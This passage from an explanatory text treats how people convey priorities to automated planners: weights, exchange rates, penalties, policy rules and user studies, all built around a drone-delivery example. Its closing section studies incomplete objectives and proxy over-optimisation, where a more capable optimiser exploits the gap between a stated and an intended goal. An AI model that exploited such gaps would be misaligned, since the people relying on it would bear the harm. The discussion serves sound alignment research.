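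Small errors in the weights often don't change which option is best. In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's first experiment, the students' faulty weights changed the best option in only 3 of 40 cases. The risk is greatest when an attribute has a high weight and the options barely differ on it, or when the choice is already close. If the dispatcher had responded to route L by raising her weight from 0.70 to 0.74, a third of the way to 0.82, one minute would have counted as much as 57 people. The planner would still have chosen Q, because it chooses P only when a minute counts as much as at least 60 people.

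A useless option may affect people as well as software. Somerville (2022), in *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, estimates that the average participant would pay around 17% more when a seemingly irrelevant option was added. If the same happens to a dispatcher, her exchange rate may change when L appears on the screen, and the planner may have no stable rate to recover.

### Other ways to ask

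Trade-off questions ask people to make two options equally good instead of giving a rating. The dispatcher might see a 30-minute flight over 300 people and say how many people a 20-minute flight would have to pass over to be equally good. If she answers 620, she accepts flying over 320 more people to save 10 minutes, which is again 32 people per minute.

With three or more attributes, someone has to choose one as the reference for the comparisons. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei asked 336 people about choosing a flat and found that the weights people gave depended on whether the reference was the most or the least important attribute. Using both references reduced the bias. They also cite earlier evidence that swing weighting gives important attributes too little weight and minor ones too much. Fischer's results fit this, since his participants gave the most important attribute more weight in trade-off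 questions than in swing questions. Two careful methods can therefore give the planner different weights for the same person.

Monat prefers to fix the ends of each scale once, without looking at the options. The dispatcher says which flight times she would call excellent and terrible, perhaps 10 and 90 minutes, and the scale doesn't change when L arrives. He thinks people see importance as stable, and that this method lets them treat it that way.

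Monat tested the idea on 42 students and staff at his university, using three cars whose prices differed by less than 1%. Fixed scales and importance weights ranked the second car above the third for everyone. Swing weights and scales fitted to the options ranked the third above the second for six people (14%). Monat counts this as an error because the third car was equal or worse on everything except its price, which was $100 lower. But someone might really want to save the $100. He also designed the examples to expose the weakness of fitted scales, and both methods picked the same best car for all but one person.

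Fixed ends are still sensible for a planner that may compare different routes every morning. But the dispatcher has to think about ranges, because "time matters more" means one thing on a scale of 10 to 90 minutes and another on a scale of 20 to 40. The software could reduce the risk further by storing "32 people per minute" and calculating the weights from it. It could also show her that figure, which is much easier to question than a weight of 0.44.

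### Compromises that no weight selects

Suppose roadworks close route Q's corridor and the planner finds route M instead, which takes 32 minutes and passes over 600 people. M is faster than R and passes over fewer people than P, so a dispatcher who dislikes both extremes might well choose it. M scores 0.4 for time and 0.375 for people, so its utility is 0.375 + 0.025w, which is at most 0.4. Since P's utility is w and R's is 1 − w, one of them is always at least 0.5, so no weight can make the planner choose M.

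The reason is the exchange rate between minutes and people avoided. Going from P to M adds 12 minutes and avoids 300 people, or 25 people per minute. Going from M to R adds another 8 minutes and avoids another 500 people, or 62.5 per minute. Anyone with a constant exchange rate who thinks the first step is worth taking must think the second is even more worthwhile. A person who wants to stop at M therefore has an exchange rate that changes between the two steps.

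A dispatcher who adjusts the weights will see the plan switch from R to P at w = 0.5 and will never see M. She may conclude that no compromise exists.

One alternative is a strict priority order, also called a lexicographic order. The planner compares routes on the most important attribute and uses the next one only to break ties. This method needs no weights, but it doesn't allow compromise. If time comes first, the planner chooses P, and it would still choose P if a route one second slower passed over nobody.

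The dispatcher can find M by setting minimum levels. If the limits are 35 minutes and 700 people, M is the only route left. The UK guide suggests using such limits to screen options before scoring them, but warns against making them tighter than necessary. These limits would reject a 25-minute flight over 701 people. On another morning they might rule out every route, as the dispatcher's three conflicting constraints did.

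A weighted sum can also use scores that follow a curve instead of a straight line. The guide recommends finding the curve by asking for the level whose value is halfway between two others. The dispatcher might say that cutting the flight from 40 minutes to 35 is worth as much to her as cutting it from 35 to 20, so 35 minutes scores 0.5. She might also say that going from 900 people to 700 is worth as much as going from 700 to 100. If the planner joins these points with straight lines, M scores 0.6 for time and 0.58 for people, and has the highest total for any w between about 0.41 and 0.59. This method requires at least one more question for each attribute, and more if the curve needs further points.

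Other functions let the attributes interact. Berry, Gervasio and colleagues (2007), in *A Preference Model for Over-Constrained Meeting Requests*, describe a calendar assistant called PTIME, which suggests alternatives when nobody can find a time that suits everyone. An earlier version used a weighted sum. It was easy to calculate, and the software could learn the weights from users' choices, but it could not express how the criteria affected each other. Berry and colleagues replaced it with a Choquet integral, which can select some reasonable compromises that a weighted sum misses. For the drone, a simple version would be

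U = a × time score + b × people score + c × the smaller of the two scores

The last term rewards balance. When a and b are both 0.2 and c is 0.6, M scores 0.38, while P and R each score 0.2.

Letting criteria interact requires more coefficients. PTIME has seven criteria, which would need seven weights in a weighted sum. Allowing every pair to interact takes 28 numbers, and allowing every possible group to interact takes 128. Berry and colleagues had users sort the criteria on the screen by importance instead of entering 28 numbers, and the software worked out coefficients to match. When a user's statements contradicted each other, the software relaxed or removed some of them without asking, because the developers thought that involving the user would add confusion. That may be reasonable for meetings, but the function can then differ from what the user entered without her knowing.

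*Within Task Preference Elicitation in Net Benefit Planning* (Lindsay, Craenen and Petrick) uses a middle course called generalised additive independence. The designer groups the attributes that affect each other, scores each group as a whole and adds up the scores. This requires someone to know in advance which attributes belong together. In a plan for a city tour, the museum and the art gallery could form one group, because a tourist who has seen one may care less about the other, while the park and the pub stay separate.

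Lindsay and colleagues' planner maximises net benefit, which is the utility of the final state minus the costs of the actions, so one point of utility offsets one unit of cost. If a delivery is worth at most 1 point and each action keeps the usual default cost of 1, then loading, flying and unloading the blood costs 3 points, and the best plan is to leave it at the depot.

### Penalties that can be outbid

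When a ban is written as a penalty, a large enough saving can outweigh it. This was true of the earlier 1,000-point penalty for crossing the school, and it is also true in a weighted utility function. Route S, which crosses the school, takes 15 minutes and passes over 350 people. Its time score is 1.25, because 15 minutes is better than the top of the scale, and its people score is 0.6875. At equal weights, S has a utility of 0.969, compared with 0.625 for Q, the best permitted route. The penalty for crossing the school must therefore be more than 0.344 for Q to score higher than S.

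Few people could judge whether a penalty of 0.344 is large. At these weights, it equals 13.75 minutes or 550 people. The penalty needed to protect the school also changes with the weights and the available routes, so a fixed penalty may stop working. At w = 0.6, the necessary penalty rises to 0.425. With equal weights, it must exceed 0.625 if the planner later finds a route across the school that takes 10 minutes and passes over 100 people.

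A designer can keep every score between 0 and 1 and set the penalty for crossing the school above 1. No saving in time or people on a single delivery can then outweigh the penalty. But if the planner adds up the scores for a whole day, crossing the school once might allow two extra deliveries that together are worth more than the penalty. A hard constraint is safer because the planner never scores the forbidden routes.

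### Policy rules

Weights help the planner choose a route for one delivery. A dispatcher who runs several drones must also decide which deliveries matter most, and she can do this with a policy, the last of Miller's five delegation methods.

In Miller's communications system, each rule assigns a value to a kind of request, which can be defined by who is asking, where the information comes from, where it is going and what it contains. In one of his examples, requests for weather information are worth 0.2. Another rule gives a value of 0.8 to a reconnaissance task's requests for weather information to be sent from a particular satellite to a particular division. The system checks the rules in order and uses the value from the first one that matches.

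A dispatcher's list might look like this:

| Order | Kind of request | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergency blood for the clinic | 0.9 |
| 2 | Any other blood | 0.6 |
| 3 | Anything else for the clinic | 0.4 |
| 4 | Everything else | 0.1 |

The order matters because the rules can overlap. If the dispatcher moved the rule "anything for the clinic" to the top, emergency blood would drop from 0.9 to 0.4. Miller therefore has commanders put the most specific rules first. But a specific rule can be too narrow. Emergency blood for the care home gets 0.6 under this list, the same as routine restocking, because the first rule mentions only the clinic. The general rule gives every unforeseen request a value, so the result doesn't show that she never considered this one.

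These values can also act as exchange rates. If the planner maximises the total value of the deliveries it makes, two routine blood deliveries, worth 1.2 together, outweigh one emergency delivery worth 0.9. The dispatcher may only have meant that emergencies come first, in which case she needs a strict priority order instead of points.

Miller's system can also give partial credit. The requester describes how fresh, accurate or reliable the information should be, and the value assigned to the request is the most points it can earn. The network manager earns some of those points for meeting part of the request, so it can divide limited bandwidth more sensibly than under an all-or-nothing rule.

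### Combining several people's priorities

A commander's policy has to fit with the policies of the officers above him. Miller's system checks a request against each level in turn, and each commander chooses how to combine his own value with the one from below. He can replace the lower value with his own, use his own as a ceiling or a floor, or take a weighted or unweighted average.

In Miller's worked example, the commander nearest the request gives it a value of 0.9. The next commander up overrides that with 0.5. The commander at the top gives it 0.7 and averages this with the 0.5, so the final value is (0.5 + 0.7)/2 = 0.6.

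The result would still have been 0.6 if the first commander had said 0.1 instead of 0.9. If the second commander had used his 0.5 as a floor, the 0.9 would have remained in effect and the result would have been 0.8. A plain average of all three values would have given 0.7. The method of combining the values matters as much here as the values themselves, and someone who sees only "0.6" cannot tell which method produced it.

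Averaging can also cancel a veto. If the second commander sets a ceiling of 0 to prohibit anyone from sending this kind of information, and the top commander then averages that with 0.7, the request goes forward with a value of 0.35. A prohibition should reach the planner as a hard constraint that is never averaged.

When there is no chain of command, Miller suggests giving each interest group's values a relative weight. His group did this for airline dispatchers, whose decisions affect crew scheduling, maintenance, marketing, finance and passengers. These weights are a further set of priorities that someone has to decide.

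An average can hide disagreement. For example, if the clinic's manager puts a weight of 0.85 on time and a representative of the residents puts 0.3 on it, the average is 0.575.

| Route | Manager (0.85) | Residents (0.3) | Average (0.575) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.575 |
| Q | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.606 |
| R | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.425 |

Averaging the weights selects Q, which is nobody's first choice but which both can probably accept. Q is almost as good for the residents as R. If M replaces Q, averaging selects P, which is the manager's favourite and the worst of the three for the residents. The averaged weight is 0.575 in both cases, and it would also be 0.575 if the two people agreed on that weight.

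The result even depends on whether the software averages the rates or the weights. The manager's weight makes a minute worth about 227 people, and the residents' weight makes it worth about 17. Averaging those rates gives 122 people per minute, which selects P over Q. Averaging the weights gives a rate of only 54, which selects Q. Both methods treat the manager and the residents equally, and neither result shows which method is fairer.

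Averaging also gives people a reason to exaggerate their weights. If the manager claims a weight of 1, the average rises to 0.65 and the planner chooses P. The residents' representative would have as much reason to claim 0.

The Government Analysis Function advises bringing people together in a workshop, where they can explain their views and challenge each other's bias. Experts estimate how each option performs, such as how many people live under a route, and the people responsible for the decision say how much that matters. If people cannot agree, the guide suggests representing the disagreement in the results. For the drone, the planner could run once with each person's weights. Weights of 0.4 and 0.55 both produce Q, so that disagreement doesn't need settling. Weights of 0.3 and 0.85 produce R and P respectively, so somebody with the authority to choose between the clinic and the residents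 should do so openly.

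## How well people set priorities for a planner

A dispatcher who understands what a weight means still has to choose one. Software can collect her choice in several ways, some of which give the planner more information than others. Suppose that for the routine delivery, with P, Q and R all permitted, she thinks saving a minute is worth flying over 32 more people.

| Way of asking | Her answer | What the planner learns about a minute |
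|---|---|---|
| Number | "32 people per minute" | It is worth 32 people |
| Slider | Sets time to 44% | About 31 people, as long as the ranges stay the same |
| Checkboxes | Ticks both time and people | 40 people, if ticked boxes get equal weights |
| Ranking | People first, then time | Fewer than 40 people |
| Choice between sample plans | Picks Q over P and R | Between 20 and 60 people |
| Question chosen by the planner | Prefers 30 minutes over 300 people to 20 minutes over 700 | Fewer than 40 people |

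The first three answers and the choice between plans lead to route Q. The ranking and the planner's question leave route R possible, because R is best for anyone who values a minute at fewer than 20 people. A number is the most precise answer, but it helps only if she can give the right one.

### One priority or several

Clare and colleagues tested two simple methods on people whose priorities kept changing. Thirty students and researchers, only one with military experience, each supervised four simulated vehicles: two unarmed aircraft, an armed aircraft and a boat. Participants had to find ten hidden targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones when orders allowed.

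There were three groups of ten operators. One group used a planner with a fixed objective function, which favoured completing many high-priority tasks and reaching them quickly. The other two groups could choose from five priorities: covering new ground, carrying out the operator's own search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. One of these groups could select only one priority at a time, while the other could select any combination. Selected priorities had a weight of 1.0 and unselected ones had 0.05, except for destroying hostile targets, which had a weight of 0 when unselected.

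Clare and colleagues did not let people enter numbers, because people tend to stay too close to whatever value they start from, a bias called anchoring. Each person flew two 20-minute missions, one with the same orders throughout and one with orders that changed every five minutes.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Area searched, targets found, tracking time, hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference between groups |
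| Targets found in the first five minutes of the changing mission | Single-priority group found the most |
| Correct answers to questions about the mission | Combination group beat the single-priority group |
| Correct relabelling of unknown targets | Both adjustable groups beat the fixed group |
| People's ratings of their own performance and confidence | Combination group highest |
| Average changes of priority | 28.3 with a single priority, 12.4 with combinations |
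| People who destroyed a target when orders forbade it | Three, all in the single-priority group |

The researchers treat the answers to questions and the relabelling as measures of situation awareness, or how well operators knew what was going on. They say the combination group did better than the fixed group on both, but the difference on the questions narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

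The single-priority group did well in the first five minutes because its orders were to cover as much ground as possible, which suited selecting one priority. That method suited mixed orders less well. If the drone's planner used the same weights, selecting only time would make a minute worth 800 people, and selecting only people would make a minute worth two people. The planner would choose P or R and never Q, so a dispatcher who wanted a compromise would have to keep switching, whereas selecting both priorities would give her Q immediately. The single-priority operators changed priorities more than twice as often as the combination group, and four of the ten complained in writing about being limited to one priority.

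Neither group could enter all its orders accurately. Ten minutes into the changing mission, the orders put tracking first, saving fuel second and destroying hostile targets third. An operator with checkboxes could select all three but had to give them equal priority. Clare and colleagues suggest that future versions could offer high, medium and low settings, or a ranking.

The researchers suspect that frequent switching gave the single-priority group more chances to break the rules, though they say inexperience, training or the design could also explain the result. It may also have been chance. If three rule-breakers were spread at random over three groups of ten, all three would fall in the same group about 9% of the time.

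A priority setting was a poor way to enforce a prohibition. The operators received their orders in a chat message, and those who could set priorities passed the ban on to the planner only by leaving "destroy hostile targets" unselected. Anyone who selected it while trying out schedules lifted the ban, and the operator's own approval was then the only safeguard against a launch. A hard constraint covering the first ten minutes would have been safer.

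In a 2010 thesis on the same experiment, *Dynamic human-computer collaboration in real-time unmanned vehicle scheduling*, Clare expected adjustable priorities to spare operators some of the mental steps in judging a plan. The results give this limited support. In the changing mission, the combination group reacted faster than the fixed group to two of four prompts, but in the mission with constant orders the groups did not differ. Adjusting priorities did not make people busier overall.

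The lack of a difference in mission performance is also weak evidence. With two groups of ten, a single comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large. The fixed function also scored different things from the adjustable ones, so the groups differed in more than how much control they had. Clare and colleagues leave open whether people chose better weights than the designers or achieved something no automated planner could have alone.

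### When people depart from the stated criteria

People may also like setting weights even when doing so doesn't improve their plans. Clare and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues (2007), in which six people planned missions for several unmanned aircraft. Some versions of the software let them change the weights on five factors: target value, risk, distance, mission time and the share of missiles used. Their instructions encouraged them to maximise target value and minimise time.

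Participants gave their highest ratings to the version that gave them the most control over the weights. They found it intuitive and trusted it more. But the best plans, judged by target value and time, came from a version that did not let them change the weights.

One explanation is that the participants wanted valuable targets and short missions but chose weights that did not reflect those preferences, as students did when they failed to adjust their weights to a new range. The other is that they wanted something the two criteria left out. In interviews afterwards, participants confirmed that they had considered more than time and target value and had decided for themselves how much risk to accept.

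The interviews suggest that participants had further goals, but people can also find good reasons for a plan after they have made it. The scores can't show which happened, because if a planner has already found the best plan for value and time, somebody who also cares about risk can at best match it on those two measures. Likewise, if the dispatcher's manager judged her by flight time alone, Q would look like a ten-minute mistake, whether she chose it to protect the people below or because she misunderstood the slider.

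A better test would show each participant both plans without labels. If she preferred the planner's version, she had probably failed to express her wishes through the weights, and if she still preferred her own, she probably had a goal that the criteria missed. Both could be true, since she might care about risk and also give it too much weight. Even then, she may not have the authority to add risk as a criterion when the mission's commander asked only for value and speed.

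Six participants are too few to show how common either problem is. They also planned in advance, with up to 15 minutes for the whole process, so the results may not apply to someone who has to change weights during a mission.

### Preset weights that experts can change

Designers can also choose weights for each kind of situation and let the operator correct them. NASA tried this in *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, where Brandt, Lachter and colleagues had experienced users (four airline dispatchers and two pilots) monitor up to 30 simulated flights from a ground station. When a flight had to divert, a planner ranked the possible airports.

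The operator first selected one of 13 "plays", such as "medical emergency". The plays were based on Miller's idea of a playbook, and each had its own weights for risk, fuel, arrival time, distance, airport services and medical facilities. In one medical emergency, the planner ranked Cheyenne above Denver because Cheyenne's trauma centre was nearer to its airport, even though Denver was closer to the aircraft. An operator who thought flight time mattered more could change the weights with sliders and ask for a new ranking.

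Participants worked for 50 minutes with these features and 50 minutes without them. They rated the weights 8.33 out of 9 for both likability and usefulness. They were also more confident that they had chosen suitable airports, averaging 7.83 with the features and 6.33 without them. But the version with the weight sliders also explained its recommendations and displayed an electronic checklist, so the sliders may not have caused the increase in confidence. Brandt and colleagues describe the study as an initial one with a small sample.

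In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming*, Strybel, Keeler and colleagues recorded when the same six people changed weights. Five changed the weight on distance when there was a fire in a lavatory. Two people changed weights for bad weather at the destination, one person did so for a fire in a wheel well, and one did so for a medical emergency. The results list no changes for four other kinds of event, such as an open cargo door.

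When five out of six experts correct the same weight, the designers should probably change the preset. If nobody moves the sliders, it is harder to tell whether the preset is good, because operators may agree with it, lack the time to change it, or be anchored to it. Clare and colleagues hoped to avoid this anchoring.

Participants took an average of 101 seconds per diversion with the new features and 64 seconds without them. They spent longer looking at the recommendations, probably even when they left the sliders alone, though the difference in those cases was not statistically significant. Strybel and colleagues ask whether the extra time led to better diversions but do not answer. An extra 37 seconds could be worthwhile if it prevented a bad choice of airport, but it may be too long in an emergency such as a fire on board.

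The sliders also helped people understand the recommendations. NASA's *Contingency Management with Human Autonomy Teaming* (2018) quotes a participant who liked being able to see how the computer's decision differed from their own. A person can learn this by moving a slider until the recommendation changes, even if they then move it back.

### What a slider's percentage means

A slider is less useful when its scale has no clear meaning. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner based on a language model that let users set the strictness of each rule from 0 to 100%. Twelve people used it for tasks such as scheduling a busy week, cooking for a dinner party and escorting members of a quarrelling family to a counselling room. Four did not understand how a particular percentage would affect the plan, and some resorted to trial and error.

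VeriPlan's percentages were hard to interpret because they affected how often the program checked each rule, not what a user would accept in return for breaking it. At each check, VeriPlan drew a sample of the rules, and a rule with a lower percentage was less likely to be included. One participant set a rule about escorting family members to 70% because she was "trying to negotiate", but this mainly made the program less likely to detect when the plan broke the rule.

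Participants also used the sliders for different purposes. Ten said the sliders helped them express their needs and preferences. Six raised the strictness of rules that the language model kept failing to follow and lowered it for those it already followed. These six participants' percentages partly reflected where the planner was failing, so anyone who later read them as a list of priorities would be misled.

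Seven participants still found the sliders particularly helpful for flexible tasks such as scheduling, though less relevant to hospital procedures. Participants rated VeriPlan as significantly more useful with sliders than without them, but the sliders made no significant difference to its ratings for performance, ease of use and satisfaction. Removing the step in which users checked the system's translation of their rules lowered the ratings for performance, usefulness and satisfaction. Confirming the rules seems to have mattered more to these users than finely controlling how strict they were. The group dropped the percentages when it built U-Define.

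Users have less need to interpret a number if they can see its effect. The interface in *Interactive multi-objective path planning through a palette-based user interface*, by Shaikh, Goodrich and colleagues, shows a robot's possible paths in grey on a map and highlights the one that matches the current settings. Users balance "quickly", "stealthily" and "safely" by moving sliders or mixing colours on a palette. They can also draw a path and compare its scores with the best available scores.

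The values of the three sliders always add up to 100. If they are set to 33, 33 and 34 and the user raises the last one to 60, the others drop to 20 each. This makes the other two aims less important even though she didn't touch their sliders, but she can look at the highlighted path to decide whether she minds.

The map can also show compromises that a weighted sum would never select. The algorithm that generates the paths measures how far each one falls short of the best level on each aim and multiplies each shortfall by that aim's weight. It then chooses the path whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. Route M, one such compromise, falls short by 0.6 of the range on time and 0.625 on people. With both weights at 0.5, its largest weighted shortfall is about 0.31, compared with 0.5 for P and for R, so the dispatcher could find M on the map.

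### Sorting priorities and choosing between plans

Users of the calendar assistant PTIME sorted criteria by importance instead of entering its 28 coefficients. According to earlier studies cited by Berry and colleagues, people are reluctant to describe their preferences to scheduling software unless doing so is easy and clearly worthwhile, or required. The people the team interviewed differed considerably in what mattered to them, so giving everyone the same weights would not have worked well.

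The users sorted the criteria into four groups. The software inferred the importance of each criterion from its group, and the trade-off between any two from their relative positions. Users could skip any question, and someone who answered none started with equal weights.

Berry and colleagues considered showing people sample schedules instead. They decided against it because it takes effort to imagine who is coming to an invented meeting, what else is in the attendees' calendars and what they prefer. Users already know much of this when they arrange a real meeting. PTIME therefore started from the sorted criteria and adjusted its coefficients whenever the user chose between real options.

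Choosing between real plans also helps people who find out what they want only as they plan, like the travellers Sun, Cao and colleagues interviewed. David Smith, a planning researcher at NASA, told Bercher and Höller in *Interview with David E. Smith* that the software then has to present plans clearly enough for users to recognise what they dislike and why.

A planner can find a person's exchange rate fairly precisely by offering a few well-chosen pairs of plans. The dispatcher's choice of Q puts her rate between 20 and 60 people per minute. The planner can then offer her a 30-minute flight over 300 people or a 20-minute flight over 700, to test whether saving a minute is worth flying over 40 more people. If her true rate is 32, she chooses the slower flight. Two more questions, testing 30 and then 35 people per minute, narrow the range to between 30 and 35.

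One careless answer can make the estimate wrong. If she picks the faster flight in the first pair by mistake, the planner will search only between 40 and 60. She will then choose the slower flight every time, and the estimate will approach 40 without ever reaching 32. A long run of answers on the same side is therefore a good reason to repeat an earlier question.

Berry and colleagues note that asking people about their preferences can also bias those preferences or even create them. A dispatcher who has never thought about the people under a route may start to care about them when every question mentions them. This could be an improvement, but the planner would not be measuring a preference she already had.

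### Letting the planner choose the questions

Narrowing the exchange rate from 20–60 people per minute to 30–35 would not change this morning's flight, because Q is the best route throughout both ranges. Questions that narrow the rate would become useful if a new route took 25 minutes and passed over 500 people. That route would be better than Q for anyone who values a minute at more than 40 people, a rate within the 20–60 range.

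Das, Doppa and colleagues (2018), in *Preference-Guided Planning*, present a planner, PGPlanner, that decides when to ask. It breaks a task into smaller ones, and at each step there may be several ways to do so. PGPlanner simulates a few steps of each option and gives it a score, s, based on the length of the plan so far, the distance still to go and any advice it has already received. It then turns the scores into probabilities and measures its uncertainty:

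p(m) = e^s(m) / the sum of e^s over all the options

U = the sum of p(m) · log(1/p(m)) over all the options

The planner asks the expert for advice when U is above 0.5. If three options each have a probability of one third, U is 1.10 (using natural logarithms), so the planner asks. If one option has a probability of 0.95 and the other two 0.025 each, U is 0.23, so the planner continues without asking.

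The expert answers with a rule, such as "if there is space on the table, put the block there". The rule can apply to a single case or to every similar task, so one answer may make later questions unnecessary.

Das and colleagues compared PGPlanner with three other methods: advice given entirely in advance, questions at random moments, and no advice. They used 12 standard types of planning problem and gave every method ten minutes per problem. PGPlanner solved the largest share of problems in all 12 types and produced the shortest plans on average. Advice given in advance did better than random questions in nine of the 12.

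Some of the advance advice went unused because the planner never reached the situations it covered. When advice did apply, it changed the planner's decision 77% of the time if the expert had given it in advance and 87% if the expert had given it in response to PGPlanner's queries. The gap varied by problem, and the researchers could write good advice beforehand for familiar puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi.

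In the PGPlanner experiment, the researchers acted as the experts. They knew the planner and the problems far better than a dispatcher would, so the experiment does not show that ordinary users would find the planner's questions easy to answer. The advice was also about finding short plans efficiently, not about what the person valued. PGPlanner may be good at getting help with a search without being good at learning someone's priorities.

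Its way of deciding when to ask would need to change for that purpose. A planner that scored the drone's routes only on flight time might be confident in P and never ask about the people below, because it can be uncertain only about things that affect its scores. A person would still have to tell it, at least once, that the number of people matters.

### Choosing a method

Numbers work best when they describe something the person already deals with. A dispatcher who has to defend her flights to local residents could think about an exchange rate of "32 people per minute", discuss it with them and use it again the next day. Few people have a similar sense of what a strictness of 70% means. Where an exchange rate is too abstract, a slider can help if the plan on the screen changes as the dispatcher moves it.

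Categories suit people who have little time and whose priorities change abruptly, as in Clare and colleagues' mission. They are also enough when the planner has only a few plans to choose from. With the experiment's weights of 1.0 and 0.05, the dispatcher can select plan P, Q or R using two checkboxes, and a more precise answer would not help her. But if her orders put one aim above another, she needs a ranking or several levels of importance.

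Sample plans are better for someone who can recognise a good plan but not explain what makes it good. The samples need to be realistic, and the person needs time to compare them, so they are less suitable in an emergency. They are also less suitable when plans are so long that the person would notice only one or two differences. A planner can reduce the work by asking only when the answer could change its choice, provided that someone has already specified which attributes it should consider.

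These methods can be combined. In NASA's ground station, the operator chose a category of emergency, which set the weights. She could then adjust the weights and see the recommended airports, with their distances in nautical miles. The drone's dispatcher could similarly choose "routine delivery" or "emergency", look at the proposed route and correct the exchange rate only if she disliked the route.

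## Objectives that leave something out

Suppose the dispatcher forgets to mention the people under the route and asks only for the fastest flight that avoids the school. The planner follows her instructions exactly and picks P, which takes 20 minutes and passes over 900 people, more than any other permitted route. If she would accept flying over 32 more people to save a minute, P is equivalent to 20 + 900/32, or about 48 minutes. Q comes to 39 and R to 43, so the omission has made this flight about nine minutes worse by her own standards.

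A better planner would not have helped. In *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) separates cases like this from those in which a system performs badly, such as a car that fails to detect an obstacle. Better software can fix the car, but when the objective is at fault, a more capable system is better at exploiting the gap between what the person stated and what she wanted. A planner that searched for longer might find a 19-minute route over 2,000 people and choose it over P, although the dispatcher would count it as equivalent to more than 80 minutes.

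People leave things out of objectives for ordinary reasons. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares an AI system's objective to a contract, since people writing either one struggle to put what they intend into terms that someone else can act on. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) lists some reasons economists have given for incomplete contracts, including mistakes, terms that are hard to enforce and the effort of drafting. Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that a person may also omit something because she is wrong about what the planner can do. A person may also include an attribute but scale its weight so badly that it hardly counts.

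### The incomplete-objective theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell asked when an omission is bound to do harm. Their model has five premises:

- The person cares about L attributes. Her utility U is continuous and rises with each of them, so "people overflown" has to become something like "people left in peace".
- The attributes share limited resources. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that also rises with every attribute. Once nothing is spare, more of one attribute means less of another.
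- The planner's objective covers only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. It is continuous and rises with each attribute it covers.
- The planner keeps improving the state until its objective is as high as the resources allow, or grows without limit.
- Each attribute has a floor, below which it cannot fall.

If the planner settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective will be at its minimum. Otherwise, the planner could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise one in its objective, and get a higher score.

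That outcome may still be good for the person, so the main theorem needs a further condition. Take any level of utility u and consider all the states that meet the resource limit and are worth at least u to her, ignoring the floors:

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

This set must be compact for every u, meaning it includes its boundary and does not extend forever in any direction. Loosely, changing the world too far in any direction makes it impossible or worse than u.

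Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds if and only if the following is true: for every incomplete objective, every omitted attribute and every level u, there is a number B such that the person's utility ends up at or below u whenever the attribute's floor is below B. (If the planner never settles, her utility keeps falling back to about u.) In other words, the planner will eventually bring her utility down to any level she names, or lower, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

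They also describe a common situation that meets the condition. In this situation, utility and resource use are both sums over the separate attributes, and every extra unit of an attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resources. As an attribute grows, the utility gained per unit of resource never increases, and it approaches zero.

### A case with two attributes

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth works through a small example with two attributes, x and y. For a drone service, x could be promptness and y quiet for the people below. Utility is x + y, the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither attribute can fall below 0. Utility is highest, at about 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32.

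Suppose the service starts with both at 3 and the planner's objective is x alone. If it uses up the spare resources before it sacrifices any quiet, the service passes through these states:

| State | x | y | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| No resources to spare | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Some quiet sacrificed | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Quiet at its floor | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The objective works well at first, and a dispatcher who checked only the early results would probably approve it. Later, each gain in promptness is worth less than the quiet lost to achieve it.

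In this example, any fixed floor on y keeps the loss finite. If y could fall to −5, utility would end at −0.68, and if it could fall to −100, utility would end at about −96. Promptness can never rise above 4.32, so it can't offset further falls in y. The theorem's "arbitrarily bad" therefore depends on how far an omitted attribute can fall.

### When the conclusion fails

Neth points out that a floor can even leave the person better off. If the service starts with x and y both at 2, utility is 4, and maximising x alone raises utility to 4.25. The compactness condition holds here too, so meeting it does not mean that a particular planner will make things worse than they were.

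An omission can also be harmless because the missing attribute matters less than the ones it competes with. In another of Neth's examples, the limit is x + y ≤ 5, utility is x + 2y and the objective is y. Each unit the planner moves from x to y lowers the person's utility by one and raises it by two, so she also benefits from keeping x at its minimum. The second premise fails if the attributes do not compete. If the shortest route always passed over the fewest people, the dispatcher could safely forget to mention them.

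The compactness condition also fails if utility has a lowest possible value, but failing the condition doesn't show that an omission is safe. Neth replaces x + y in the first example with a function that ranks every state in the same order but stays between 0 and 1. The planner still sacrifices y and ends up far from the best state.

Neth proposes a simpler condition called Actual Balance. It holds when some attribute the objective omits is above its floor today, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. When it holds, a planner that fully maximises the objective will leave the person worse off than if it had done nothing. The service that starts at 3 and 3 meets this condition, but the one that starts at 2 and 2 does not. A dispatcher could apply it by asking whether any possible gain in speed would make up for ignoring the residents completely.

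These results describe where optimisation ends and don't show how soon the harm begins. A planner choosing among P, Q and R can do no worse than P. A flawed planner may also be better than the alternative. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) notes that people employ financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, because the advisers' competence is worth more than the difference in values. If the dispatcher's only other option is a van that takes 60 minutes, even P, at 48 minutes, is better for her.

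Most of the support for the theorem is mathematical. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate it with a simulated content-recommendation website whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and the community's well-being. Whichever two of these the objective included, overall utility eventually fell below its starting level. The simulation uses the model's assumptions, so it is not independent evidence that they hold for real websites. NeurIPS's summary of the paper's reviews (*Consequences of Misaligned AI*, 2020) records a concern about whether the results apply to real systems. Neth cites Gao and colleagues (2023), who saw the same rise and fall when they trained systems on a simplified measure of reward.

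### Shapiro's condition for a safe omission

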